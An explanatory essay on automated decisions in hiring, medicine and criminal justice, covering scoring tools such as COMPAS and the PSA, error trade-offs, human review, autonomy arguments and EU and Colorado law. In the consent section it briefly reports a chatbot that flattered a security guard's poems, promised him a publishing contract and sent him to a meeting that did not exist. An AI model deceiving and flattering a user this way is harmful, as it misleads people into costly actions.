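# Human autonomy and concentrated power in automated hiring, healthcare and criminal justice decisions

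## How scores and recommendations enter decisions about people

An automated decision about a person is one that software makes or that is based on a score, ranking or recommendation from software. Employers use software to sort job applications, hospitals to read scans, health insurers to assess claims, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence. In most of these settings, a human still approves the result. People disagree about how much that human really decides, how much say the applicant, patient or defendant still has, and whether a few suppliers now have too much influence over everyone involved.

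Some of the software adds up a few points for each fact on a short list. Some uses machine learning, in which a program learns from past examples how to combine its inputs, and some runs on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of it first produces a number, which a threshold turns into a category such as "recommend" or "high risk", and people act on the category.

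### A job application

A graduate who applies to a large company's training scheme may compete with thousands of others. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example of about 10,000 applications for 100 roles in the *Key findings* of its 2026 report on recruitment. Yes-or-no "kill questions" first remove anyone who lacks, for example, the right to work in the country. Software then scores each remaining applicant's CV, written answers, interview transcript or performance in a game. High scorers go on to a hiring manager. A score below the threshold can mean rejection before any recruiter has looked at the application, as the ICO warns in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

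*AI-powered talent matching*, by the recruitment software company Eightfold, explains how the company scores job candidates. Pretrained language models turn each résumé and job description into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system adds other measurements, such as how recently the applicant used a skill and which kind of employer they would probably join next. Another model then estimates the applicant's chance of success. It was trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidate and job, using data on who advanced, who got the job and who did well in it. The recruiter sees a rating of zero to five stars. A model trained this way learns what past recruiters liked as well as what makes a good employee, and the recruiter can't tell from the stars how much each contributed. An audit of the model covered more than 29 million candidate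 assessments from 2024 and 2025, according to Eightfold's *Responsible AI* page.

Other tools show letter grades, or a plain yes or no. An employer can also ask a language model directly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested this by telling a model to act as a hiring manager, giving it a job posting and a candidate profile, and requiring a one-word answer, yes or no. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tried six forms of the question on four language models, with 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Numerical scores generally tracked differences in qualifications better than pass/fail answers did. When a model compared two résumés, their order changed which one it picked. So whoever chooses the answer format affects who gets through, probably without thinking of it as a hiring decision.

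### A scan and an insurance claim

In medicine the input is often an image. A neural network trained on earlier images with known diagnoses scores each suspicious spot on a woman's mammogram, and the program marks the spots that score above a threshold. A radiologist reviews the image and the marks, then decides whether to call the woman back. Other products only reorder the queue so that radiologists see the most worrying scans first.

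Health insurers use software to help decide whether to pay for care that a doctor requests, such as an operation or more days in a nursing home. The software checks the request against coverage rules, or predicts from similar patients how long this one should need care. Typically the insurer approves requests that pass and sends the rest to a nurse or physician, who may refuse them. That reviewer works for the organisation that would pay the bill, while the patient's own doctor has to argue the case from outside it. Hospitals and insurers have also begun to use language models, for instance to summarise the records that a reviewer reads.

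### A defendant

Courts use risk assessment instruments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. About two thirds of US counties in one survey used such a tool before trial, according to Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most instruments in use are conventional statistical models. They could identify only one working system built on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

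Judges see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether to release someone before trial. It uses nine recorded facts, which its developers chose by analyzing about 750,000 past cases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial readiness* page. They had to exclude a similar number of cases because the records had gaps or the person had stayed in custody. Someone in custody cannot skip a hearing, so the tool is based only on people whom judges had been willing to release.

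*Public Safety Assessment* (2020), by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, publishes the full points table. As an example, the table can be applied to an invented defendant, a 21-year-old man arrested for theft who has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year.

| Recorded fact | Points: missing court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
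|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result on the report | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

If he were 23, his new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 4. If the current charge were a violent one, he would gain two points in the last column, enough to trigger the violence flag. The pending charge adds more points to the new-arrest column than any other item, and prosecutors have not yet proved it in court.

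Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores to be calculated by software, not by hand. The report must show the defendant's answers on all nine factors, so a defence lawyer can check the calculation. Each locality first writes a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. The judge may depart from the matrix, according to the same organization's *How the PSA Works*, so the scores alone do not determine release or detention.

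COMPAS, a commercial tool for courts, prisons and probation services, is also a weighted sum, but its maker keeps the weights to itself. In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the company Northpointe (now Equivant) printed the formula for the violence score with a letter where each number belongs. In words:

violence score = weight × history of violence + weight × problems with education and work + weight × history of breaking supervision rules − weight × age − weight × age at first arrest

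Age strongly affects Northpointe's score for violence. In Northpointe's own example, a man of 51 who was first arrested at 33 and has five arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences scores low. A man of 25 with the same record of violence and a first arrest at 16 scores high. The formula leaves out the current offence because Northpointe found that it did not help to predict later violence in general. The PSA, by contrast, adds two points towards its violence flag if the current offence is violent. The two tools predict somewhat different things for different groups, but a defendant might fairly wonder why the current charge matters in one court and not in another.

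The software then converts the sum into a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 within a comparison group of other offenders. Deciles 8 to 10 count as high risk, so "high" means roughly the top 30% of the comparison group. The agency that uses COMPAS chooses the group.

### Errors, AUC and thresholds

Predictions can be wrong in two ways. A false positive predicts something that is absent or doesn't happen, as when software rates a defendant "high risk" who would have stayed out of trouble, or marks a harmless spot on a scan. A false negative misses something that is there or would have happened, such as a tumour the software leaves unmarked. The error that hurts the person being judged differs by field. In criminal justice, a false positive hurts the defendant. In hiring, where software is used to find good candidates, a false negative hurts the applicant, and the employer rarely discovers the mistake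 because it never sees the work of people it didn't hire.

The share of correct predictions is a poor guide to a tool's quality. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers mostly report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend got a higher score from the tool than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counted as half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1.

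Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, citing a review by Desmarais and colleagues, report areas under the curve (AUCs) of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. Ties aside, this means that when one defendant who had the predicted outcome is paired with one who did not, the tools score the wrong defendant as higher risk in 27% to 36% of pairs. The adjectives attached to these values are best ignored because they vary by source. Desmarais and colleagues call the range "good to excellent". On the scale in R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, "excellent" begins at 0.71, whereas Northpointe's guide calls 0.70 to 0.75 "moderate to strong".

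An AUC also doesn't show how well a score works at the threshold a court or employer uses. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) tested COMPAS on people on probation and got an AUC of 0.71. Police rearrested 16.9% of the low-risk group, 32.7% of the medium-risk group and 53.8% of the high-risk group. Rearrest rates rose with risk level, but about 46% of the people labeled high-risk were not rearrested.

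Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. A lower bar for "high risk" catches more people who will reoffend and also more who will not. How far to go is a value judgement, and a little algebra shows why. Let p be the probability that a defendant commits an offence if released. Suppose detention would prevent it, and compare the harm of that offence with the harm of detaining someone needlessly. Detention does less expected harm when

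p × (harm of the offence) > (1 − p) × (harm of a needless detention)

A detention threshold of 50% risk treats an offence and a needless detention as equally bad, while a threshold of 20% treats one offence as being as bad as four needless detentions. A court cannot determine from rearrest data which ratio is right. The calculation also leaves out the harm that detention does to people who would have reoffended.

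Someone has to choose the cut-offs between risk categories. Under the Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, a man in US federal prison with a general score of 45 is in the high category, while a woman with the same score is in the medium one. There may be a good reason for this difference, since a tool that treats women like men can overstate women's risk. In hiring, capacity often determines the cut-off. A company with 10,000 applicants and time for 500 interviews will turn away 95% of the applicants without an interview, however good they are.

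Errors can also affect groups differently. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had been labeled low risk. Other researchers have disputed the analysis. The disagreement arises partly because, when two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot have equal error rates for both and also make the same label mean the same risk for each.

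### Who has control

The affected person is the applicant, patient or defendant the decision is about. The reviewer is the recruiter, clinician, judge or official who sees the software's output and can accept or change it. Their interests are different but easily confused. A judge who is free to ignore the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) keeps all of a judge's usual control, but that freedom gives the defendant no control. Publishing the table of points used to calculate the score gives the defendant something to contest.

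Three kinds of organisation shape these scores and recommendations. The deployer is the employer, hospital, insurer or court that uses the software. It can usually adjust some settings, though perhaps fewer than one would expect. At pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on online games, employers influenced the model mainly by choosing which current staff it learned from, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The vendor sells the finished tool and decides what goes into the score and what the reviewer sees. The AI provider develops the general models on which vendors and deployers build. The vendor Eightfold tried several language models and kept those that worked best, which suggests that a vendor can change its supplier. When it does, the employers using its tool get the new model whether or not they asked for it.

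One organisation can hold two of these roles. Workday sells a tool that grades applicants from A to D and uses it on its own applicants, as it explains in *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*.

### The arithmetic of review

Does a human check reduce errors? Suppose the software errs in a share e of cases. Reviewers catch a share d of those errors, and wrongly change a share w of the outputs that were correct. The final error rate is then

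e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases (e), and reviewers correct 30% of its errors (d) but wrongly change 5% of its correct results (w). In 1,000 cases, the software gets 100 wrong, and reviewers fix 30 of those and leave 70. They also introduce errors in 45 of the 900 it gets right. The total is 115 errors, or 11.5%, which is worse than the software's 10% alone.

Review reduces errors only if e × d is larger than (1 − e) × w, where e is the software's error rate, d is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change, and w is the share of right outputs they change. If the software errs in 10% of cases, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. If it errs in 2% of cases, they must be more than 49 times as likely. Accurate software is therefore hard to improve through review, even when reviewers aren't tired and don't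 trust it too much.

The formula also shows that the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the software's recommendation, reveals little about accuracy by itself. *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* tells agencies to expect staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. If a tool with two possible outputs errs 10% of the time, overrides in 10% of cases could remove every error or double the error rate to 20%, depending on which cases the staff override.

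Reviewers may also catch one kind of error far more often than the other. In a case study in the ICO's chapter on *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager sees each candidate marked red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The manager will probably notice a weak candidate marked green, but has almost no chance of noticing a strong one marked red. Most of the employers that the ICO spoke to thought their tools merely supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 it contacted were probably letting the software decide (*Introduction*). It had picked employers that seemed likely to use such tools, so the proportion can't be applied to employers in general.

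## Philosophical arguments about autonomy and the right to a human decision

Personal autonomy is, roughly, the capacity to run one's own life. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are their own and don't come from manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency means that the person can act on them, which requires real options. In policy commitments to protect "human autonomy", the term often refers to only one of the two. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for which Prunkl was a lead writer, now has a section on autonomy.

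Prunkl derives two questions to ask about any AI system. Does it distort people's beliefs, motives or decisions without good reason? And does it limit their basic liberties or opportunities, or stop them from carrying out decisions that matter in their lives?

The question about distortion is more pressing for a reviewer. A recruiter who sees a two-star rating before opening a CV may find the CV weak and believe that opinion is her own. Prunkl borrows a test from the philosopher John Christman, which is whether the person would feel alienated from the decision if she reflected on it critically. An employer would have to ask its recruiters, because it can't tell from how often they agree with the software. Prunkl also warns that people who routinely hand over decisions may lose the competence to make them.

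Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* uses "autonomy" for two different losses in court: judges may feel pressure to conform to a risk score, and courts judge defendants by the behaviour of people with similar profiles. The first loss reduces a judge's professional independence, while the second affects the person who may go to jail.

The first question for an affected person is whether automation leaves them with fewer options, and it doesn't always. Every rejection removes an option, whether a person or software makes it. A more accurate decision can also add options, as when a defendant whom a nervous judge would have detained goes home, or an applicant from an unknown college gets an interview. These people gain agency by Prunkl's definition, so automation doesn't inherently reduce autonomy. But accuracy doesn't give anyone a say in what the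 software should look for, such as whether an employer wants people who do the job well or people who stay for five years.

In a hypothetical case, Ana applies for a job as a payroll clerk, and the employer rejects her because software scores her below the threshold. A fair recruiter with plenty of time would also have rejected her, because she has never done payroll work and many other applicants have. The software therefore took away no option she would otherwise have had. If she has a complaint, it must be about something other than losing the job, such as how the decision was made.

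### Understanding a decision and answering it

Researchers have worked hard on making software explainable, but Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, point out that they have paid much less attention to why anyone should have a right to an explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases such a right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to tell decision-makers what one needs and values, to plan around their rules, and to challenge their mistakes. Her argument runs:

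1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has power over their prospects and they can't realistically avoid it.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanation.

For step 3 she uses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the employers used personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and they need an explanation as well as a scrap of evidence. Someone who learns only that her credit score counted against her can't tell what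 the employer thought it measured, or whether it measures that. She needs to know the rule and the employer's reasons for it.

Step 4 is harder because a short explanation may be too vague to use, while a detailed personal one is expensive to prepare and may be unreadable. Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and giving people free help from experts, much like the help caseworkers give in welfare offices. She points to an Australian program that looked for benefit overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct false debts without knowing how the program had handled their own files.

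That program had a rule simple enough to state, but a model trained on millions of past careers, like Eightfold's, may not have one. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a 2025 summary by their research group, MINT.

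When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms such as punishment, Vredenburgh would forbid opaque procedures if people can't learn how to comply with the rules. She accepts rougher explanations for benefits such as jobs, and admits that a simplified account of a complex model can mislead people into thinking they understand it. Judging a tool by its outcomes avoids that danger. An audit might well show that the tool rejects too many good candidates, but Ana wouldn't learn from it what to do before her next application.

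Human decisions are opaque too. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) notes that there is no generally accepted theory of how thinking arises in the brain, and that people often can't explain how they reached a conclusion. A defendant may find a criminal court as opaque as an algorithm. This is a good objection to the view that human decisions are preferable because they are transparent. It does little to weaken Vredenburgh's argument, because the right she defends also binds human bureaucracies, such as the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, her opening example.

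On Vredenburgh's argument, Ana has grounds for complaint even though the result was right. If she learns that the employer wants payroll experience, she can take a course. She would also want to know whether the software had marked her down for the two years she spent caring for her father, since that could hurt her again when she applies for a job she is qualified for. How much the employer must tell her is less clear. Vredenburgh takes no position on how far the right extends into the labour market, and notes that US discrimination law requires employers to justify their decisions only once there is evidence of unfairness. She thinks a rejection by one employer matters less than a refusal of credit.

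That reasoning is weaker if many employers use the same tool. She similarly argues that a detailed explanation of any one credit model matters less when banks use a variety of them. The philosophers Creel and Hellman go further, arguing that arbitrary algorithms are wrong when they exclude people from many employers at once.

### Systems that people could reasonably endorse

In *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, part of their book *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) ask whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse it. One of their cases is IMPACT, a tool for scoring teachers in Washington, DC. According to the chapter *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, the city fired teachers who scored in about the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011.

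The harm to the teachers doesn't by itself show that the city wronged them, because schools may fire people for good cause. Nor is the tool obviously unfair, since its errors may fall evenly on all teachers. Rubel and colleagues find the wrong elsewhere:

1. Respect for people as self-governing requires that institutions not subject them to systems they couldn't reasonably endorse.
2. Teachers couldn't reasonably endorse losing their jobs over scores that are a poor guide to their teaching.
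3. So the city wrongs a teacher whom it fires on the basis of such a score.

A person can therefore have a complaint even when the result was right. If the employer's tool is reliable and measures things that matter for payroll work, Ana could reasonably endorse it even if it rejected her. If its scores are close to random, the employer has wronged her, even though a fair recruiter would also have turned her down. A real recruiter who spends twenty seconds on each CV may also be using a method she could not reasonably endorse.

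The weak point is the word "reasonably". An employer with 10,000 applications may think a cheap and rather noisy filter is reasonable, and applicants who benefit from it may agree. Respect for self-government doesn't determine how reliable a tool must be before someone who loses out should accept it. That depends partly on the stakes, and a teacher's existing job presumably deserves more protection than one of the twenty jobs Ana applied for.

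### Judgement by statistics about others

Another common complaint is that statistical tools don't treat people as individuals:

1. Institutions should judge people on their own conduct or merits.
2. A risk score or applicant ranking judges people by how others with similar records turned out.
3. So institutions that rely on it fail to treat people as individuals.

One defence of step 1 is Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The problem with step 2 is that it applies to almost all judgement. The fair recruiter who turns Ana down also judges her by other people, having seen clerks without payroll experience struggle. Huq adds that designers can give software any relevant information that is reasonably available, including information about the individual. Governments also require seatbelts and vaccinations based on population statistics, so he sees no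 obvious reason why they may not use such statistics for bail and parole.

The seatbelt comparison isn't convincing. Everyone in a car has to wear a seatbelt, whereas risk scores are used to single out particular people to bear a heavy burden. The 21-year-old defendant in the PSA example couldn't change his age, but he would have had a lower new-arrest score at 23.

Huq finds more force in a narrower argument from philosophers of evidence. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now. She is probably right, but she would believe the same if it were red. A friend who looks at the screen would notice the difference. The argument is that courts need evidence like the friend's when they decide whether someone committed a crime, because if they convicted on statistics alone, obeying the law wouldn't lower a person's chance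 of punishment, and the threat of punishment wouldn't deter. But Huq thinks the argument doesn't apply to bail or parole decisions, because they are predictions. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest and doesn't give the individual grounds for complaint.

Vredenburgh's argument applies to a defendant who has changed his life since his last conviction, because he has an interest in being able to affect what happens to him. A tool that uses only his age and his old convictions gives him the same score whatever he did last year. This complaint is about which facts the tool uses, so designers can partly address it by adding recent conduct.

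Ana could likewise ask the employer to consider evidence about her in particular when it is easy to get, such as her results on a short payroll exercise. If she fails the exercise, as the fair recruiter would expect, the individual-treatment argument supports no further claim.

### The right to a human decision

A right to explanation, to a reliable tool or to individual evidence doesn't require that a human decide. The argument for a human often starts with someone like Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into the result. As an argument:

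1. People who face a serious loss should be able to put forward facts and reasons that bear on their case.
2. A human can take in facts that the software's designers left out, and the software can't.
3. So people who face a serious loss have a right to a human decision after the software has produced its result.

The word "after" is needed because people choose the training data, design and goal of every such tool, so every automated decision involves some human judgement. If that judgement were enough to satisfy the right, no automated decision could violate it.

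Huq rejects the conclusion. He argues that reviewers also add errors, and that what matters is the mix of mistakes across all cases. He expects wealth, education and class to affect who appeals, and some people to appeal with false stories that a reviewer can't easily detect. If the tool lacks an important fact, he would rather improve the tool for everyone than correct decisions one at a time.

This objection is strong against reopening every case but weaker against correcting provable mistakes. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because their records are wrong. All 1,000 appeal, and reviewers reverse 40 of the 50 wrong refusals. If reviewers reconsider everything and also reverse 10% of the 950 correct refusals, they add 95 errors, and the total number of errors rises from 50 to 105. If they accept only documents that prove a mistake in the record, and wrongly reverse just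 5 correct refusals, the total falls to 15. These numbers are invented, but they show that Taylor's case supports a right to correct the record much better than a right to have a human reconsider the whole decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems, so helping Taylor doesn't rule out repairing the tool.

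Technology has also weakened step 2. Huq was writing about programs that predict from fixed inputs, but a language model can read a letter in which Taylor explains the mix-up, so a human is no longer needed to take in an unexpected fact.

Huq also doubts that human decisions matter because they show respect. A hurried official who ranks people and perhaps dislikes them can be more humiliating than a machine. Some people hope for mercy, but by its nature nobody has a right to it. He suspects that what remains may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and suggests instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that doesn't rest on flawed training data and that meets ordinary professional standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports his view and predicts that the public may one day demand AI decisions.

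Solove and Matsumi (2023) answer arguments of this type in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that machines wouldn't necessarily improve on humans, even though humans decide badly and judges often treat similar cases differently, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, since he wouldn't give machines decisions with an ethical component. That may exclude more than he intends, since even the threshold for detention before trial rests on a value judgement. Huq could reply that people can make that judgement in advance and build it into the tool. The dispute would then be about whether someone should be free to depart from it when a case looks different from anything the designers anticipated.

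A human signature doesn't guarantee a human decision either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, which aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it, but if the referee revises it, the agency investigates the discrepancy. Under such a scheme, the claimant gets a signed ruling with reasons, but the referee may not have decided the case on the basis of those reasons.

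People should be able to waive a right to a human decision, because some will reasonably prefer the machine. A woman who learns that software misses fewer tumours than the radiologists at her hospital may want the software's reading to prevail. A rule that a doctor must always have the last word would override her judgement, even if it was meant to protect her autonomy. Her choice is easier because she and the hospital both want the correct diagnosis. A patient whose insurer offers her a faster automated decision has more reason for caution, because the insurer saves money when it refuses a claim.

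In Ana's case a human decision would not change the result, and by assumption there is no error to correct. If she still wants one, she presumably wants someone to have considered her and to answer for the refusal. Huq would say that this isn't enough to justify a right. Her wish is understandable, but it is hard to show that an employer with 10,000 applicants must satisfy it if that means giving up, say, a better test. Lawmakers could still create a right on other grounds, since Shany (2023) finds that they have justified new human rights by broad political support as well as by moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

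### Consent and the illusion of opting

An opt-out lets a patient who trusts the software accept its use and an applicant who distrusts it refuse. But the philosopher Eugene Yu Ji (2026) gives reasons to doubt that it restores control in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Ji complains that research on human oversight usually examines whether the judge, physician or recruiter operating the system exercises sound judgement, and neglects whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

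Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change a person's life, can't easily be undone and leave other possible lives behind. People can also drift into such a change by small steps without noticing that they are committing themselves, or convert to it under pressure. The argument is then:

1. To opt for a future, a person must be able to understand what it opens and closes, to question the terms on which it is offered, and to revise the plan.
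2. AI systems that rank and recommend paths can weaken those abilities and leave every outward sign of choice in place.
3. So a person's consent, or failure to object, doesn't show that she was in control.

Ji's examples are mostly about careers, and two of them show people acting without being forced. In one, a security guard in Guangdong showed his poems to a chatbot, which praised them, promised him a publishing contract and sent him to a meeting that didn't exist. In the other, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is also automating the junior jobs the degree used to lead to.

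In hiring, the argument also applies to what happened before the rejection. A job site may have kept recommending payroll work to Ana, leading her to turn down other training. Even if the rejection was fair, she would still have lost that year. Ji wants institutions to keep records of the assumptions behind their recommendations and offer second chances when a recommended path fails.

The objection is that people have always drifted, steered by parents, teachers and job markets long before software, and that few people meet Ji's standard in any of their choices. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but replies that AI shortens a slow process of trial and error, so that a path looks settled too early. This is plausible for a chatbot that someone consults every day, but less so for a program that scores one application. Ji offers no measurements of how often it happens. The charge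 of neglect also fits research on human oversight better than the whole field, since Vredenburgh, like Kaminski and Urban, starts from the affected person.

An opt-out may do little for ordinary reasons that don't depend on Ji's larger theory. If the only alternative to automated screening is not to apply, ticking the box doesn't show what Ana wants. If she can ask for a human reader, she doesn't know whether that reader will be better than the software, how long she will wait, or whether the reader will see the software's score anyway. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, don't accept that informed consent is dead. They attribute that view to too rigid an idea of consent, and they base a right to explanation on trust.

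Levesque (2024) uses the phrase "analog privilege" for a pattern in which well-off people get human attention and everyone else gets automation, and uses legal services and content moderation as case studies. Huq fears that better-off people would use a right to human review the most, and Levesque's examples suggest that they already get human review without such a right. Huq also doubts that individuals exercising a right one at a time can correct an imbalance of power. An applicant who opts out is still subject to domination if the employer can ignore her choice or later change the terms.

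## What laws and courts require of human reviewers

Legislators have created rights to a human decision, although philosophers have not agreed that people should have one. The laws differ most in how a person's involvement affects an employer's duties. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy rules, an employer avoids most duties if a person takes a real part in the decision. Under Colorado's new law, duties can arise because a person looked at the score. A recruiter who reads a two-star rating may therefore exempt the employer from most duties under one law but create duties under another.

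### The EU rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may still automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Where the employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can give her point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

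In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that having an employee click "confirm" is not enough to avoid the rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. But the authorities accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to draw up a shortlist, so the contract exception can cover mass hiring.

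The Court of Justice of the EU widened Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, nobody could have given the customer a proper explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't made the decision.

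Vendors of hiring software are in a similar position to SCHUFA if employers reject nearly everyone who scores below a threshold. But SCHUFA scored people for its own business, whereas a vendor often processes applications on an employer's instructions, which leaves the employer with most of the responsibility under the GDPR. The court also put no figure on "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumer loans in almost all cases when the score is too low. It is harder to say whether the ruling would cover a score that employers follow 70% of the time.

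In February 2025 the same court decided what an explanation must contain. After an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a formula would not. This is close to what Vredenburgh thinks people need to plan around an institution's rules.

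In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for employers to reject applicants by software alone. Applicants would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

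### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, whether or not the software decides alone. These systems include tools that filter job applications, assess credit or help the police estimate whether someone will reoffend, as well as AI in many medical devices.

Article 14 requires the company that builds the system to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output while neglecting evidence against it. A company can probably do much of this with a good manual, a clear screen and an override button. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell affected people that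 it is using the system on them. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case.

Article 86 gives a person the right to have the deployer explain what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies when the decision was based on the system's output and significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even when a human made the final decision.

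Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. White & Case note that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, outside that chapter, so it formally seems to have applied since August 2026. But Chapter III contains the provisions that define a high-risk system, and a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right until those provisions apply.

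### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's broad 2024 AI law, which never took effect. From 1 January 2027, the new law covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services. Its main duties apply when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

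Under the Attorney General's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, an employer that says its recruiters see a tool's scores but make up their own minds has to prove it. Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2, which presumes influence when a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that a tool can also influence a decision without anyone looking at a score, by filtering or narrowing what the decision-maker sees.

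In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, but evidence of this review can probably rebut it. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

According to Staney, the evidence can include an independent analysis of substantial information other than the score, and proof that the reviewer had the necessary time, authority and expertise. A decision that went against the software's output also helps. But an override shows only that a reviewer can disagree, not that she disagrees in the right cases, and an employer might encourage a few overrides just to have them on file.

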